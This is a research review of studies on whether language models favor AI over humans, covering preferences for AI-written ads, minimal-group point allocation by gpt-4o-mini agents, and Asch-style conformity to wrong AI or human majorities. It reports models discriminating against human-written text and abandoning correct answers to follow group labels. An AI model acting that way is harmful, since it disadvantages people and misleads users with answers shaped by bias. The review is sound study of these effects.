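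People's preferences also vary by task. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people favored algorithms for objective forecasts and distrusted them in matters of taste. A model that had learned both attitudes from human writing would prefer a human's prose and an algorithm's forecast, even if it belonged to neither group.

### Unlabeled ads, abstracts and film summaries

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave their models no labels. They based their design on studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under, for example, Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. In their version, writing style replaced the name as the only sign of who the author was.

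The materials were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote alternative descriptions. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, with every pair presented in both orders.

The researchers tried to give both versions the same content. For the products, GPT-4 reduced the human ad to a list of features, and the writing model wrote its ad from that list. For the papers, the model received the full text without the abstract, along with a length limit, because its abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the human ones. The films were less tightly controlled, because the model received only a title and year and had to rely on what it had already learned about the film.

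The choosing model had a practical task, such as picking one paper for a literature review. *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, prints the full product prompt, which told the model that its client wanted a decision even if the products were more or less identical. This made the model an adviser without assigning it a human or AI identity.

A preference for AI-written ads could simply mean that the ads were better. To check, Laurito and colleagues had research assistants make the same choices without knowing who had written each ad. If the AI-written ads were better in ways that matter to a buyer, people should have favored them too.

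| Text | Writer | People who chose the AI text | Models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product ads | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product ads | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The result is clearest for products, where models chose GPT-4's ads 53 points more often than people did. The gap is much smaller for abstracts and disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human ones, so part of the models' preference for them may reflect quality.

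The human comparison is the weakest part of the study, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. Only 13 assistants took part, six for each type of text, and they were not real customers. They could also say that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. In the earlier version, the researchers conceded that models might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice signs of quality people miss. In that version, they also removed the instruction to make the ads attractive, to test whether the AI ads won by overselling. Most models still chose GPT-4's ads about as often.

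The order of the two texts can also affect a model's choice. Llama 3.1 picked the first of two product ads 73 percent of the time when GPT-4 had written the AI version. Laurito and colleagues give an example of how this position bias can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text regardless of content in 80 percent of cases and chooses by content in the other 20 percent, where it takes the AI text nine times out of ten. Because each text comes first half the time, the AI text wins 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent of all choices, although the model prefers it 90 percent of the time when it chooses by content. With both orders included, position bias pulls the result toward 50 percent, so the models' real preference may be stronger than the percentages in the table.

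### A group preference or a taste for a style

Laurito and colleagues interpret their results as implicit discrimination against humans as a class. They suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose makes a model favor whatever the prose describes. They do not assume that the models recognized the AI texts as AI-written, and they did not test whether they did. They also leave open a more familiar explanation, that the models may have been reacting against marks of class, nationality or other social identities that human writing sometimes carries and AI text lacks.

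*Favoritism*, as defined earlier, requires two parties that differ only in group. The passages with swapped labels meet that condition because the text stays the same. The product ads don't, because the human-written and AI-written ads differ in wording throughout. To favor AIs as a group, a model would also have to detect, in some sense, which ad an AI wrote. It could prefer the AI's ad without detecting this, simply because it likes that kind of prose.

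Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to answer a narrower question, whether each model especially liked its own writing. The five models served as both writers and choosers, so the results for each type of text form a five-by-five table. Żatuchin describes each cell with the equation

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of choices in which chooser j preferred writer i's text to the human one. The overall average is μ, a_i is the general appeal of writer i's text, and b_j is chooser j's general tendency to prefer AI text. The term γ applies only when the writer and chooser are the same model, and e_ij is the residual. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own text minus the average of the other twenty.

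For the products, those averages were 78.8 and 77.5 percent, so a model's own text gained 1.3 points. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Żatuchin recalculated it under all 120 ways of matching the five choosers to the five writers. In 29 of them, the gap was at least as large as the real one. Across all three types of text, the gain was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97 percent chance of detecting a gain of five points, so a large preference for a model's own prose is unlikely in these data, though a small one is possible. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest. The analysis uses the original team's public counts, so anyone can check it.

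The reanalysis makes self-favoritism an unlikely explanation, but models could still favor AIs in general. Models that treated all AIs as their in-group would prefer AI text to human text without singling out their own, much as the table shows. But group membership alone can't explain the difference between two AI writers. All five models chose GPT-4's product ads over the human ones, at rates of 77 to 95 percent, but they chose GPT-3.5's at only 55 to 76 percent. Something about the text mattered, although the models could still be giving a smaller bonus for AI authorship.

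Familiarity is a plausible explanation for models' preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models that judged text gave higher scores to whatever they found easier to predict, regardless of who had written it. AI prose may well be easier for another AI to predict, and models would then prefer it without any notion of belonging to a group. In another experiment that Żatuchin reviews, rewriting both answers in a single style reduced judges' preference for their own output by a third to a half. This suggests that style accounts for much of this preference, but not necessarily all of it.

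Models showed no preference for their own text, but they may in other settings. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines whether models that screen job applicants favor writing that resembles their own output. According to Żatuchin's review, the study found biases that differed from model to model. The five models in the product experiment are also old, and none was released after 2024. On present evidence, a shared preference for a style explains the results better than group loyalty does. A stronger test would change the style and keep the author fixed, for example by having people write ads in GPT-4's style.

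### Why a label can hurt text that wins without one

Across these experiments, models often prefer AI text when they aren't told its source, but labeling the same kind of text "AI" makes them favor it less.

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's literary passages 49.4 percent of the time, which is about chance, but chose its product ads 89 percent of the time.

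The two effects can also occur together, because style and label give the model different information. In Haverals and Martin's science fiction exercise, GPT-4 moved the bus story to a space shuttle, while Queneau's version was full of invented alien words. Models chose GPT-4's version in 78.9 percent of runs without labels, 46.2 percent when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and 84.6 percent when it was labeled as human-written. The models apparently liked the passage but were less willing to choose it when told that an AI had written it. This result comes from a single exercise with fewer than 40 runs per condition.

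The product ads could provide a larger test if a researcher repeated the choices with correct labels, swapped labels and no labels. If the result resembled the science fiction exercise, GPT-4's ads would do best when labeled as human-written and worst when labeled correctly. The result might differ, though, because an "AI-written" label may matter less on an ad for a kettle than on a literary passage.

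None of this shows which group a model places itself in, because a model could prefer passages labeled human for any of three reasons. It may see itself as an AI and defer to people. It may have learned from human writing to judge as a human reader would, and so favor its own in-group. Or it may identify with neither group and use the label only as a clue to quality.

The unlabeled texts are no more informative. A model that chooses an AI's ad could be favoring other AIs, but a model that took itself to be human could choose the same ad because it found the prose clear. People's choices are also ambiguous, since the participants who preferred passages labeled as human-written may have been loyal to human authors or may have expected them to write better.

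To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to keep the passages and labels fixed and change the assigned identity. If the gap depends on the model's identity, telling a model that it is an AI should shrink the 34-point gap or reverse it. Telling it that it is human should widen the gap, or leave it unchanged if the model was already judging as a human reader. If the label is only a clue to quality, the gap should stay the same under both identities. The unlabeled ads would make a poorer test, because a model that couldn't tell which ad came from an AI couldn't favor its own group.

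## Dividing points between a group of AI agents and a group of humans

In *Will LLM-powered Agents Bias Against Humans?*, which also circulates as *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents divide points between their own group and another group. The other group consisted of other agents in one setting and supposedly of humans in the other. Points have no style or quality, so the agents can't have been reacting to good prose.

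All 64 agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the agent-only setting, the researchers split them at random into two equal groups. In the human setting, all 64 formed one group, and the researchers told each agent that everyone in the other group was human, although no people took part.

On each trial, an agent chose one column of a payoff matrix for two recipients, whom it knew only by student number and group. It received nothing from its own choice. The agents stored reflections on past trials in memory, which could influence their later choices.

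### What a column number means

When the recipients came from different groups, the in-group member had the top row. Low column numbers favor the top row, column 7 treats both recipients equally, and high numbers favor the bottom row. One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this order, but the printed matrices are clear. The three families of matrices are named for how much the out-group member loses when the in-group member gains. Each cell below gives the in-group member's points first.

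| Matrix family | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12 and −21 | 6 and −9 | 0 and 0 | −21 and 12 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 and 6 | 15 and 9 | 12 and 12 | 7 and 18 |
| Half-penalty | 19 and −14 | 7 and −8 | −2 and −2 | −14 and 19 |

The total is roughly fixed only in the equal-penalty matrix, although the appendix describes the task as dividing a fixed total. Moving from column 7 to column 1 lowers the two recipients' combined total by 9 points in the double-penalty matrix and raises it by 9 in the half-penalty matrix. In the half-penalty matrix, the fair choice takes two points from each recipient.

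An agent that wanted the highest total in the half-penalty matrix would therefore choose column 1 or column 13, the two ends, which have the same total. Even a slight preference for its own group would make it choose column 1, so favoritism is likely to look largest in this family. The double-penalty matrix is a stricter test, because an agent that favors its own group there lowers the total.

The baseline is the average column chosen when both recipients are from the same group. Favoritism is how far the average falls below that baseline when one recipient is from each group.

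### Favoritism toward the in-group, except against humans

| Other group | Matrix family | Mixed pair | Two in-group members | Two out-group members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
| Agents | Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Agents | Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |
| "Humans" | Double-penalty | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.86 |
| "Humans" | Equal-penalty | 6.72 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
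| "Humans" | Half-penalty | 6.95 | 7.05 | 6.94 |

With agents on both sides, the mixed-pair average was about 2.1 columns below the baseline in the double-penalty family, 2.7 in the equal-penalty family and 3.8 in the half-penalty family. All three differences were statistically significant. The largest possible shift is about six columns. In the equal-penalty matrix, each column is worth one point, so an average of 4.17 gives the in-group member about 14.8 points and the out-group member about 9.2.

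When the other group was described as human, the difference almost disappeared. The mixed-pair averages were within about 0.2 columns of the baseline, and no difference was significant. In the equal-penalty matrix, the in-group member received about 12.3 points and the human 11.7.

Maximizing the total can't explain the whole pattern in the agent-only setting, since the agents also favored their group in the double-penalty matrix. But it may have increased their favoritism in the half-penalty matrix. Wang and colleagues similarly write that biased choices are easier to endorse when they bring the in-group large gains at a small loss to the other group.

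A preference for low column numbers can't explain the favoritism either, since the agents' choices reversed when the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix. The human description still reduced the bias after the swap. The researchers ran this check on only one of the three families, but nothing about the other two makes such a preference more likely.

The agents may still have had a small bias in the human setting, even though the difference there was not significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that a bias of up to about one column could have gone undetected in the half-penalty family, and a somewhat smaller one in the others. Even a one-column bias would be far below the 3.8 columns in the agent-only setting, so the human description clearly reduced favoritism.

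The agents' choices also changed over time, which the averages don't show. In the agent-only setting, choices for mixed pairs drifted steadily toward the in-group. In the human setting, the averages for the three kinds of pair gradually converged, so the agents may have been less even-handed at the start. Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to reflection and memory. An agent that has recorded a decision to support its group may repeat that decision without becoming more attached to the group.

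All 64 agents were copies of gpt-4o-mini, so the experiment shows how much that model's answers vary but provides little evidence about other models. Chen found that a group label alone led the same model to give in-group members 2.72 points more out of ten when giving was free, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly. If those newer models also split evenly in Wang and colleagues' agent-only setting, a human label would have no favoritism to reduce.

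### A norm that depends on belief

Wang and colleagues explain their results by two separate tendencies. They think the model learned to favor its own side from the many examples in human writing. They also think it learned a "human-norm script", a tendency to treat people well, during pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They think this script restrains favoritism only when the agent believes a real human is present.

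When the researchers undermined the agents' belief that their counterparts were human, the agents again favored their own group in all three matrix families. This result also supports the role of belief, since it shows that the word "human" alone is not always enough to make the agents treat both groups equally. Wang and colleagues caution that their evidence comes only from simulations and that they don't know how far the bias would carry over to deployed systems.

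The proposed norm resembles trained deference, but it would come from pretraining rather than the later training to help users. gpt-4o-mini went through both stages, so researchers can't tell from its behavior which one mattered. They could learn more by giving the same task to a model before and after its training as an assistant.

The results also fit a norm of fairness better than a norm of favoring humans. If the agents had a constant bias toward humans and a separate bias toward their own group, the two would have to cancel almost exactly in every family. The bias toward humans would have to equal 2.1 columns in one family, 2.7 in another and 3.8 in the third. This is possible, because a matrix that encourages extreme choices could strengthen both biases, but a simpler explanation is that the human description led the agents to ignore group membership.

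The spread of the answers supports the simpler explanation. An average near 7 could also come from some agents favoring humans and others favoring their own group, but then answers for mixed pairs would vary more than answers for same-group pairs. In the double-penalty family, the standard error in the human setting was 0.16 for mixed pairs, and 0.16 and 0.15 for the two kinds of same-group pair. If the agents made similar numbers of choices for each kind of pair, they seem to have treated a classmate and a human much as they treated two classmates.

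Other evidence makes a general norm of favoring humans less likely. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, models saw the past performance of a human expert and an algorithm and then bet on one. They chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had performed worse. Betting on someone's accuracy is different from giving them points, so models could still have a norm about fair treatment, but it would not make them prefer humans in every kind of decision.

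### What the agents took themselves to be

The researchers call the first setting "agent vs. agent", but the agents may not have understood it that way, since the printed prompts describe both allocators and recipients as students and never as AIs. According to the paper, the agents did not see the personal details in their profiles during the task, so an agent may have known only that it was a student in a group.

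The paper quotes the reasons one agent, Student 32, gave for its choices. In the half-penalty matrix, when both recipients belonged to the same group, it chose column 7 and called the result fair. When the recipients belonged to different groups, it chose column 1, which gave 19 points to "my classmate in Group A" and took 14 from the other student. Three examples chosen by the researchers can't establish what caused the agents' choices, but they show that this agent spoke as a student.

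The favoritism in the agent-only setting is therefore weak evidence that AIs side with AIs. It may only show that a model playing a student favors other students in its group. The setup also closely follows Tajfel's original study, whose participants, according to Age of the Sage, all attended the same school. A model that had learned about *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* from its training text could have recognized the task and reproduced the result.

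Models often recognize what a simulation is for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of simulations that use language models, counted a simulation as failing its "unawareness" test if at least half of the models questioned recognized the goal. Only 17.3 percent of simulations of strategic interaction and social dilemmas passed, compared with 60.5 percent of those on social cognition.

Chen argues that agents are not just reciting minimal-group theory, because they favored the out-group after watching their own group favor it. This is a good argument about agents that have seen how their group behaves, but it is less helpful here because the printed task prompt contains no record of how others allocated their points.

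People don't normally tell a student that everyone on the other team is human, so the statement in the human setting implies that someone in the study is not. The agents may have concluded that they were AIs, and may also have realized that the researchers were testing how AIs treat people, in which case an even split would be the safe answer. The appendix does not print the statement's exact wording, so it is hard to judge how strong the hint was.

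As a control, the researchers could have told the agents that everyone in the other group was left-handed. If favoritism had disappeared then too, a special norm toward humans would not be needed to explain the result. The researchers could also have told the agents explicitly that the other group consisted of AIs, which would show whether the word "human" mattered or whether any statement about the others' nature had the same effect.

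The agents' group also differed in size between the two settings, with 32 members in one and 64 in the other. Allocators received nothing from their own choices, but the prompt told them that their final outcome depended on how others allocated points. An agent might favor its group because it expects the other members to do the same, and it might expect humans to behave differently from rival students. Wang and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of these expectations from that of a norm about how to treat humans.

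### Which accounts survive

The experiment changed the counterpart label but never told the agents that they were human, so it can't show whether giving them a human identity would reverse their favoritism. Its results still constrain each of the three accounts.

The identity account is hard to reconcile with the results if the agents took themselves to be AIs. In the human setting, the boundary between the teams was also the boundary between humans and AIs, so under that account favoritism should have persisted or grown. The account can be right only if something else, such as the proposed norm, overrode the agents' loyalty to their group.

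A common in-group identity explains the result better if the agents took themselves to be human students. Hearing that the other group was also human could then have reduced favoritism without reversing it, as happened here. However, agents playing human students would probably have assumed that the rival students in the agent-only setting were human too, so this explanation requires that the explicit label made their shared humanity more prominent.

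The instruction account can explain this result without changes. The agent may treat a free choice between named groups as an invitation to take sides, and could then read the word "human" as a sign that the researchers expect fairness. But the account could have explained almost any other result too, so this one is weak evidence for it.

In the strong form of the trained-deference account, humans receive more points whatever identity the prompt assigns. An even split does not fit this form unless group loyalty happened to cancel the deference. An even split fits well with a weaker form, in which training makes a model treat humans fairly. It fits less well with deference that depends on the assistant role, because the prompt made the agent a student with no user to serve. Such deference could still explain the result if the model kept some of its assistant behavior while playing the student.

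The researchers could rule out shared humanity as the explanation by telling the agents in the human setting, "You are an AI, and so is everyone in your group," and checking that they accepted it. If the agents still split the points evenly, a norm toward humans or a response to the wording would be the likelier cause. If favoritism returned, their earlier fairness may have depended on seeing themselves as human, although the new sentence could also have prompted them to side with the AIs. The researchers could test that possibility by listing the same facts among routine session details.

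## Following a wrong majority of AIs or of humans

A model that agrees with a mistaken group gives up a correct answer, whereas an allocator loses nothing by dividing points between strangers. Soffer and colleagues tested whether group membership affects how often models give up correct answers in this way. They told each model which group it belonged to, showed it seven peers who had all given the same wrong answer, and counted how often it switched to that answer.

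### Conformity in people

Solomon Asch described the experiment behind this method in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated one student among six to eight others and asked each in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for him, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who compare such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but Asch's 123 participants accepted the majority's answer in 36.8 percent of those 12 rounds. About a quarter of them never did. Jetten and Hornsey point out in *The line between conformity and resistance* (2014) that participants resisted about twice as often as they conformed.

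Asch interviewed the participants afterward. Some had decided that the majority must be right, while others went along in order "not to spoil your results".

*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) added group membership to Asch's task. According to a teaching summary, *Abrams et al (1990)*, the participants were psychology students, and the three people working for the experimenters posed as students of either psychology or ancient history. Some participants gave their answers aloud and others wrote them privately. The percentages below are calculated from the average number of conforming answers in the nine rounds with a wrong majority.

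| Majority | Answers aloud | Private answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (in-group) | 58% | 33% |
| Ancient history students (out-group) | 8% | 26% |

The 32 percent conformity in this study is the overall rate across all four conditions. Soffer and colleagues cite it as the rate when nobody mentioned groups, but the experiment had no such condition. The closest substitute for that baseline is Asch's result of 31.8 percent for a majority of three. Comparison with it suggests that an in-group audience raised conformity and an out-group audience lowered it, although Asch's figure comes from a different experiment.

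The large gap also appeared only when participants answered aloud. The two private conditions did not differ significantly. The private conditions may be the fairer comparison for Soffer and colleagues' experiment, because the model's peers there are lines of text that can't react to its answers.

### Seven scripted peers

The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. One of the nine tasks was a text version of Asch's task, with lines made of equals signs. Four others tested knowledge, mostly of science, and the remaining four required several steps of deduction.

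In each trial, the model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it got the same question again, with no memory of its first answer, below the answers of seven participants. Each answer was a letter with no argument for it. The researchers labeled each participant's answer with a group and stated the model's own group in the system prompt.

| Grouping | What the prompt told the model | Labels on the peers |
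|---|---|---|
| Team color | It was in Group Blue, and the others were in Group Blue or Group Green | "Group Blue" or "Group Green" |
| AI or human | It was an AI assistant, and the others were "AI assistants like you" or human participants | "AI assistant" or "human participant" |
| Model family | It was, for example, a Qwen model, and the others were Qwen models like it or GPT models | The name of the model family |

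For every condition, including the neutral baseline, the researchers calculated

conformity rate = trials answered with the majority's wrong answer ÷ scored trials

A trial was scored if the model had solved the question alone and then gave a readable answer. If it switched to a wrong answer other than the majority's, the trial stayed in the denominator but did not count as conformity. Such switches made up 4.4 percent of the data, so unstable answers probably explain only a small part of the conformity.

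The system prompt also told the model to choose the single correct option, so a model that acted out loyalty to its group would be disobeying an explicit instruction. This makes the experiment harder to explain with the instruction account than one in which the model divides points freely.

### AIs against humans, and other groups

Models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of trials at the neutral baseline. The rates with group labels were as follows.

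| Grouping | In-group majority | Out-group majority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team color | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4% (AIs) | 11.8% (humans) | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |

Labeling the wrong majority as AIs raised conformity by 4.2 points (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 7.0). Labeling it as humans lowered conformity by 1.4 points, which was not significant. The interval for that change runs from a drop of 4.4 points to a rise of 1.5, so the human label could have had a modest effect. Its effect was clearly smaller than that of the rival team's label, which lowered conformity by 9.1 points.

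The direct comparison between AI and human majorities is the strongest evidence in the AI-human test, with a gap of 5.6 points (interval 3.4 to 7.8). The researchers did not apply a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gap would remain significant after such a correction, but the increase for a majority of the model's own color might not.

Soffer and colleagues write that the boundary between AIs and humans produced the strongest in-group favoritism of the three. It did produce the largest average increase over the baseline for the in-group, but the increases of 4.2, 3.1 and 3.1 points are too close to rank. The AI-human boundary also produced the smallest gap between the in-group and the out-group.

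Most of the reported identity effects are averages over the 12 models, and Llama-3.2-3B is an outlier. It followed the unlabeled majority in 40.8 percent of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9 percent. Any identity label made it conform less, even one that placed the majority in its own group. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the increase in conformity to a majority of AIs grows to 4.6 points, and the increase for a majority from a model's own family becomes significant.

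All these effects are much smaller than the 50-point gap among people who answered aloud and closer to the gap of about 7 points among those who answered privately.

### What a true identity leaves open

In the AI-human test, the researchers always told the model that it was an AI, so the results show the effect of drawing attention to that identity, not of changing it.

In the worked example's terms, the 5.6-point gap in favor of AIs is the sum of a lean toward answers labeled "AI" and a swing toward the model's own group. Testing the model under only one assigned identity can't separate the two. The lean could even favor humans, if a larger swing hid it.

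A tendency to follow AIs more than humans might reflect an expectation that AI assistants are good at science questions. Psychologists would call this *informational* conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, as distinct from *normative* conformity, in which they go along to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that models also show normative conformity, although the factors that influenced conformity differed greatly between models.

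In the model-family test, conformity to a majority of GPT models was only 6.9 percent, well below the neutral baseline, which counts against the explanation that models simply trust answers from AIs. An AI peer's influence therefore depended on whether the prompt placed it in the model's group, as self-categorization theory predicts. The evidence is incomplete because GPT was the out-group for every model, so the models may have been responding to something else they associate with the name.

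The instruction account also remains possible, because the phrase "AI assistants like you" emphasizes similarity and a model might take it as a hint about whose answers to follow. The researchers could test this by deleting "like you", or by keeping the peers' labels and removing the statement about the model.

### Why models did not discount humans

Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why a human majority did not lower conformity as the other out-groups did. One is that models are trained to defer to humans, which may cancel the lower weight they would otherwise give to an out-group.

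The other is that models may have already taken the baseline's unlabeled participants to be people. The label "human participant" would then add almost no information, and conformity would stay near 13.3 percent even if models had no special regard for humans. In that case, the baseline would measure conformity to an out-group for any model that took itself to be an AI.

The gap between in-group and out-group majorities doesn't depend on the baseline, so it partly tests whether the baseline explains the result. If the baseline were the whole explanation, we would not expect the AI-human gap to be smaller than the others. But it is less than half the gap for team colors, and their intervals do not overlap. Something other than the baseline therefore seems to have reduced the effect of the human label.

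Trained deference could be that factor. For team colors, swapping Blue and Green made almost no difference, so the 12.2-point gap is almost entirely swing. If being an AI produced an equally large swing, a constant lean of 6.6 points toward humans would reduce the gap to the observed 5.6. But nothing shows the two swings are equal. Being told "you have been assigned to Group Blue" may make a group more prominent than being told about fellow AI assistants in a shared study does.

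The strong form of the trained-deference account predicts more conformity to humans than to AIs, but the models conformed more to AIs. Any trained deference to humans was therefore too weak to determine which majority they followed more. Soffer and colleagues make a related point about *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Training on people's ratings rewards a model for pleasing the person it answers, but not for pleasing a third party such as a peer in a list.

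Soffer and colleagues found that models still followed AIs more than humans, which also differs from Wang and colleagues' finding that describing the other group as human removed nearly all favoritism when agents divided points. The prompts may explain the difference, since Soffer and colleagues told the model it was an AI, while Wang and colleagues had it play a student. The tasks also measure different things, because a model can treat people fairly without trusting their answers.

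### A correct dissenter from the other group

In another version of Asch's experiment, one other person gave the correct answer, and participants made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Breaking the unanimity helped many participants answer correctly even when the dissenter was wrong. When he chose a line that was further off than the majority's, errors still dropped to 9 percent.

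Soffer and colleagues had the fourth of the seven peers give the correct answer. Without labels, this *correct dissenter* made no significant difference on average. Conformity was 14.1 percent with the dissenter and 13.3 percent without. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 points. When more peers gave the correct answer, the small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong one until the correct peers approached a majority, so they seem to have responded to how many peers gave each answer.

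With labels, the dissenter's group mattered.

| Majority | Correct dissenter | Team color | AI or human | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | None | 16.4% | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| In-group | In-group | 16.9% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| In-group | Out-group | 22.5% | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| Out-group | None | 4.2% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| Out-group | In-group | 2.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| Out-group | Out-group | 5.4% | 12.5% | 7.1% |

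A dissenter from the same group as the majority had very little effect. When the majority came from the model's own group and an outsider gave the correct answer, conformity to the wrong answer rose in all three groupings: team colors, model families, and AI versus human. When the majority came from another group and the dissenter came from the model's own, conformity fell significantly for team colors and model families, but not for AI versus human.

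One possible explanation is that the boundary between groups is more noticeable when one of the seven peers has a different label than when all seven have the same one. Another is that the model discounts whatever the out-group says, so the correct answer loses support when an outsider gives it.

The discounting explanation fits the AI-human test less well. Models did not significantly discount a unanimous human majority, so it is unclear why they would turn away from one human's answer. The salience explanation doesn't have this problem.

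Soffer and colleagues warn that an AI agent could side with several AI reviewers more firmly after a human reviewer objects, but the evidence is weak. Conformity to the AI majority rose by 2.5 points (interval 0.1 to 5.0) when a human gave the correct answer, and a correction for multiple comparisons would probably make this result nonsignificant. The corresponding increases for team colors and model families were about twice as large and more certain.

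### Answers with step-by-step reasoning

The models in these tests had to answer with only a letter. The researchers then repeated the experiment with *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conformity to the unlabeled majority fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent.

Most identity effects also shrank. Averaged over the three groupings, conformity was 8.1 percent with an in-group majority and 5.6 percent with an out-group majority, and neither rate differed significantly from 6.7 percent. But the two rates differed significantly from each other, so reasoning had not entirely removed the effect of group membership.

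The remaining difference came mainly from team colors and model families. With team colors, models conformed to their own side in 8.0 percent of trials and to the other side in 4.8 percent. In the AI-human test, they conformed to AIs in 8.1 percent of trials and to humans in 7.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Lower conformity limits how much conformity can differ between groups, which could make the identity effects look weaker than they are. But this can't be the whole explanation, because conformity to the rival team did not fall: it was 4.2 percent without reasoning and 4.8 percent with it. This suggests that reasoning reduced both the discounting of outsiders and the influence of insiders.

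With reasoning, a correct human dissenter lowered conformity to a majority of AIs from 8.1 to 6.9 percent, whereas without it the same dissenter had raised conformity. A correct dissenter reduced conformity in all four combinations of AI and human, by 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. This looks more like Asch's result, although the effect is far smaller.

Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learn group bias from human writing as a statistical habit, which would be easier to override than a motive that evolved in people. The instruction account explains the same result at least as well, because a model that works through a logic problem has a better basis for its answer than a hint about whose side it is on.

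Reasoning may be unreliable protection in practice. Soffer and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning often left out cues that had influenced their answers, so a model could use an identity label without mentioning it. They also cite a finding that reasoning makes models less willing to accept a majority that is right. Reasoning also takes more computation, so developers who limit it to save money could bring the identity effects back.

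### Safety credentials and a changed role

In an additional experiment, Soffer and colleagues replaced the group labels with safety credentials. They described some peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others as lacking that status. They told the model that it had the credential, that it lacked it, or nothing about its own status. Only this experiment assigned models opposite roles in groups of unequal status, so it is the closest the study comes to telling a model it is human. The rates below are averages over the two credentials when models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

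| What the model was told about itself | Majority with the credential | Majority without it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% | 20.6 |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% | 13.4 |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% | 7.1 |

The lean and the swing can be separated here. The lean toward peers with the credential is the average of 20.6 and 7.1, or about 14 points, close to the 13.4 points when the prompt did not mention the model's standing. The swing is half the difference between those two figures, or about 7 points, so the peers' label mattered about twice as much as the model's assigned identity.

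Models always conformed more to peers who had the credential, even when told that they lacked it themselves. If "AI" and "human" worked like these credentials, telling a model it was human would narrow the gap between how much it conforms to AI majorities and to human ones, but wouldn't reverse it. However, a safety credential sounds like a reason to trust someone, and being human is less clearly a reason to trust someone's answer to a science question.

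Telling models they were "unaudited" instead of "audited" reduced the gap from 20.2 to 10.9 points, while telling them they were "unaligned" instead of "aligned" reduced it from 21.0 to 3.3. The larger effect could come from role-play, because "unaligned" may suggest a character who distrusts approved systems, whereas a missing audit implies little about how a system behaves.

The credential also outweighed shared membership when a dissenter gave the correct answer. Models without the credential followed a credentialed majority in 18.9 percent of trials, and the rate rose to 23.8 percent when a peer who also lacked the credential answered correctly. The highest rate in the experiment, 35.8 percent, occurred when the model and the majority had the credential and the correct dissenter did not.

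### Human experts and newer models

Credentials may also explain a result that seems to contradict the AI-human test. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models earlier answers to questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgment, and attributed them to friends, human experts or other language models. The models conformed significantly more to the human experts, even when the experts were wrong. When one human expert and one language model disagreed, the models also revised their answers more readily toward the expert.

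This preference for experts may have little to do with their being human, since they also have credentials. In Soffer and colleagues' test, the humans had no stated expertise, and models followed AIs more. The two results are compatible if expertise affects models' choices more than group membership does, as the safety credentials did. Comparing human experts with AI experts would show how much of the preference remains when both sides have the same credential.

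Newer models still conform, at least when the group's answer is plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in a missing word 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose from a list of words, first alone and then after seeing that other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often.

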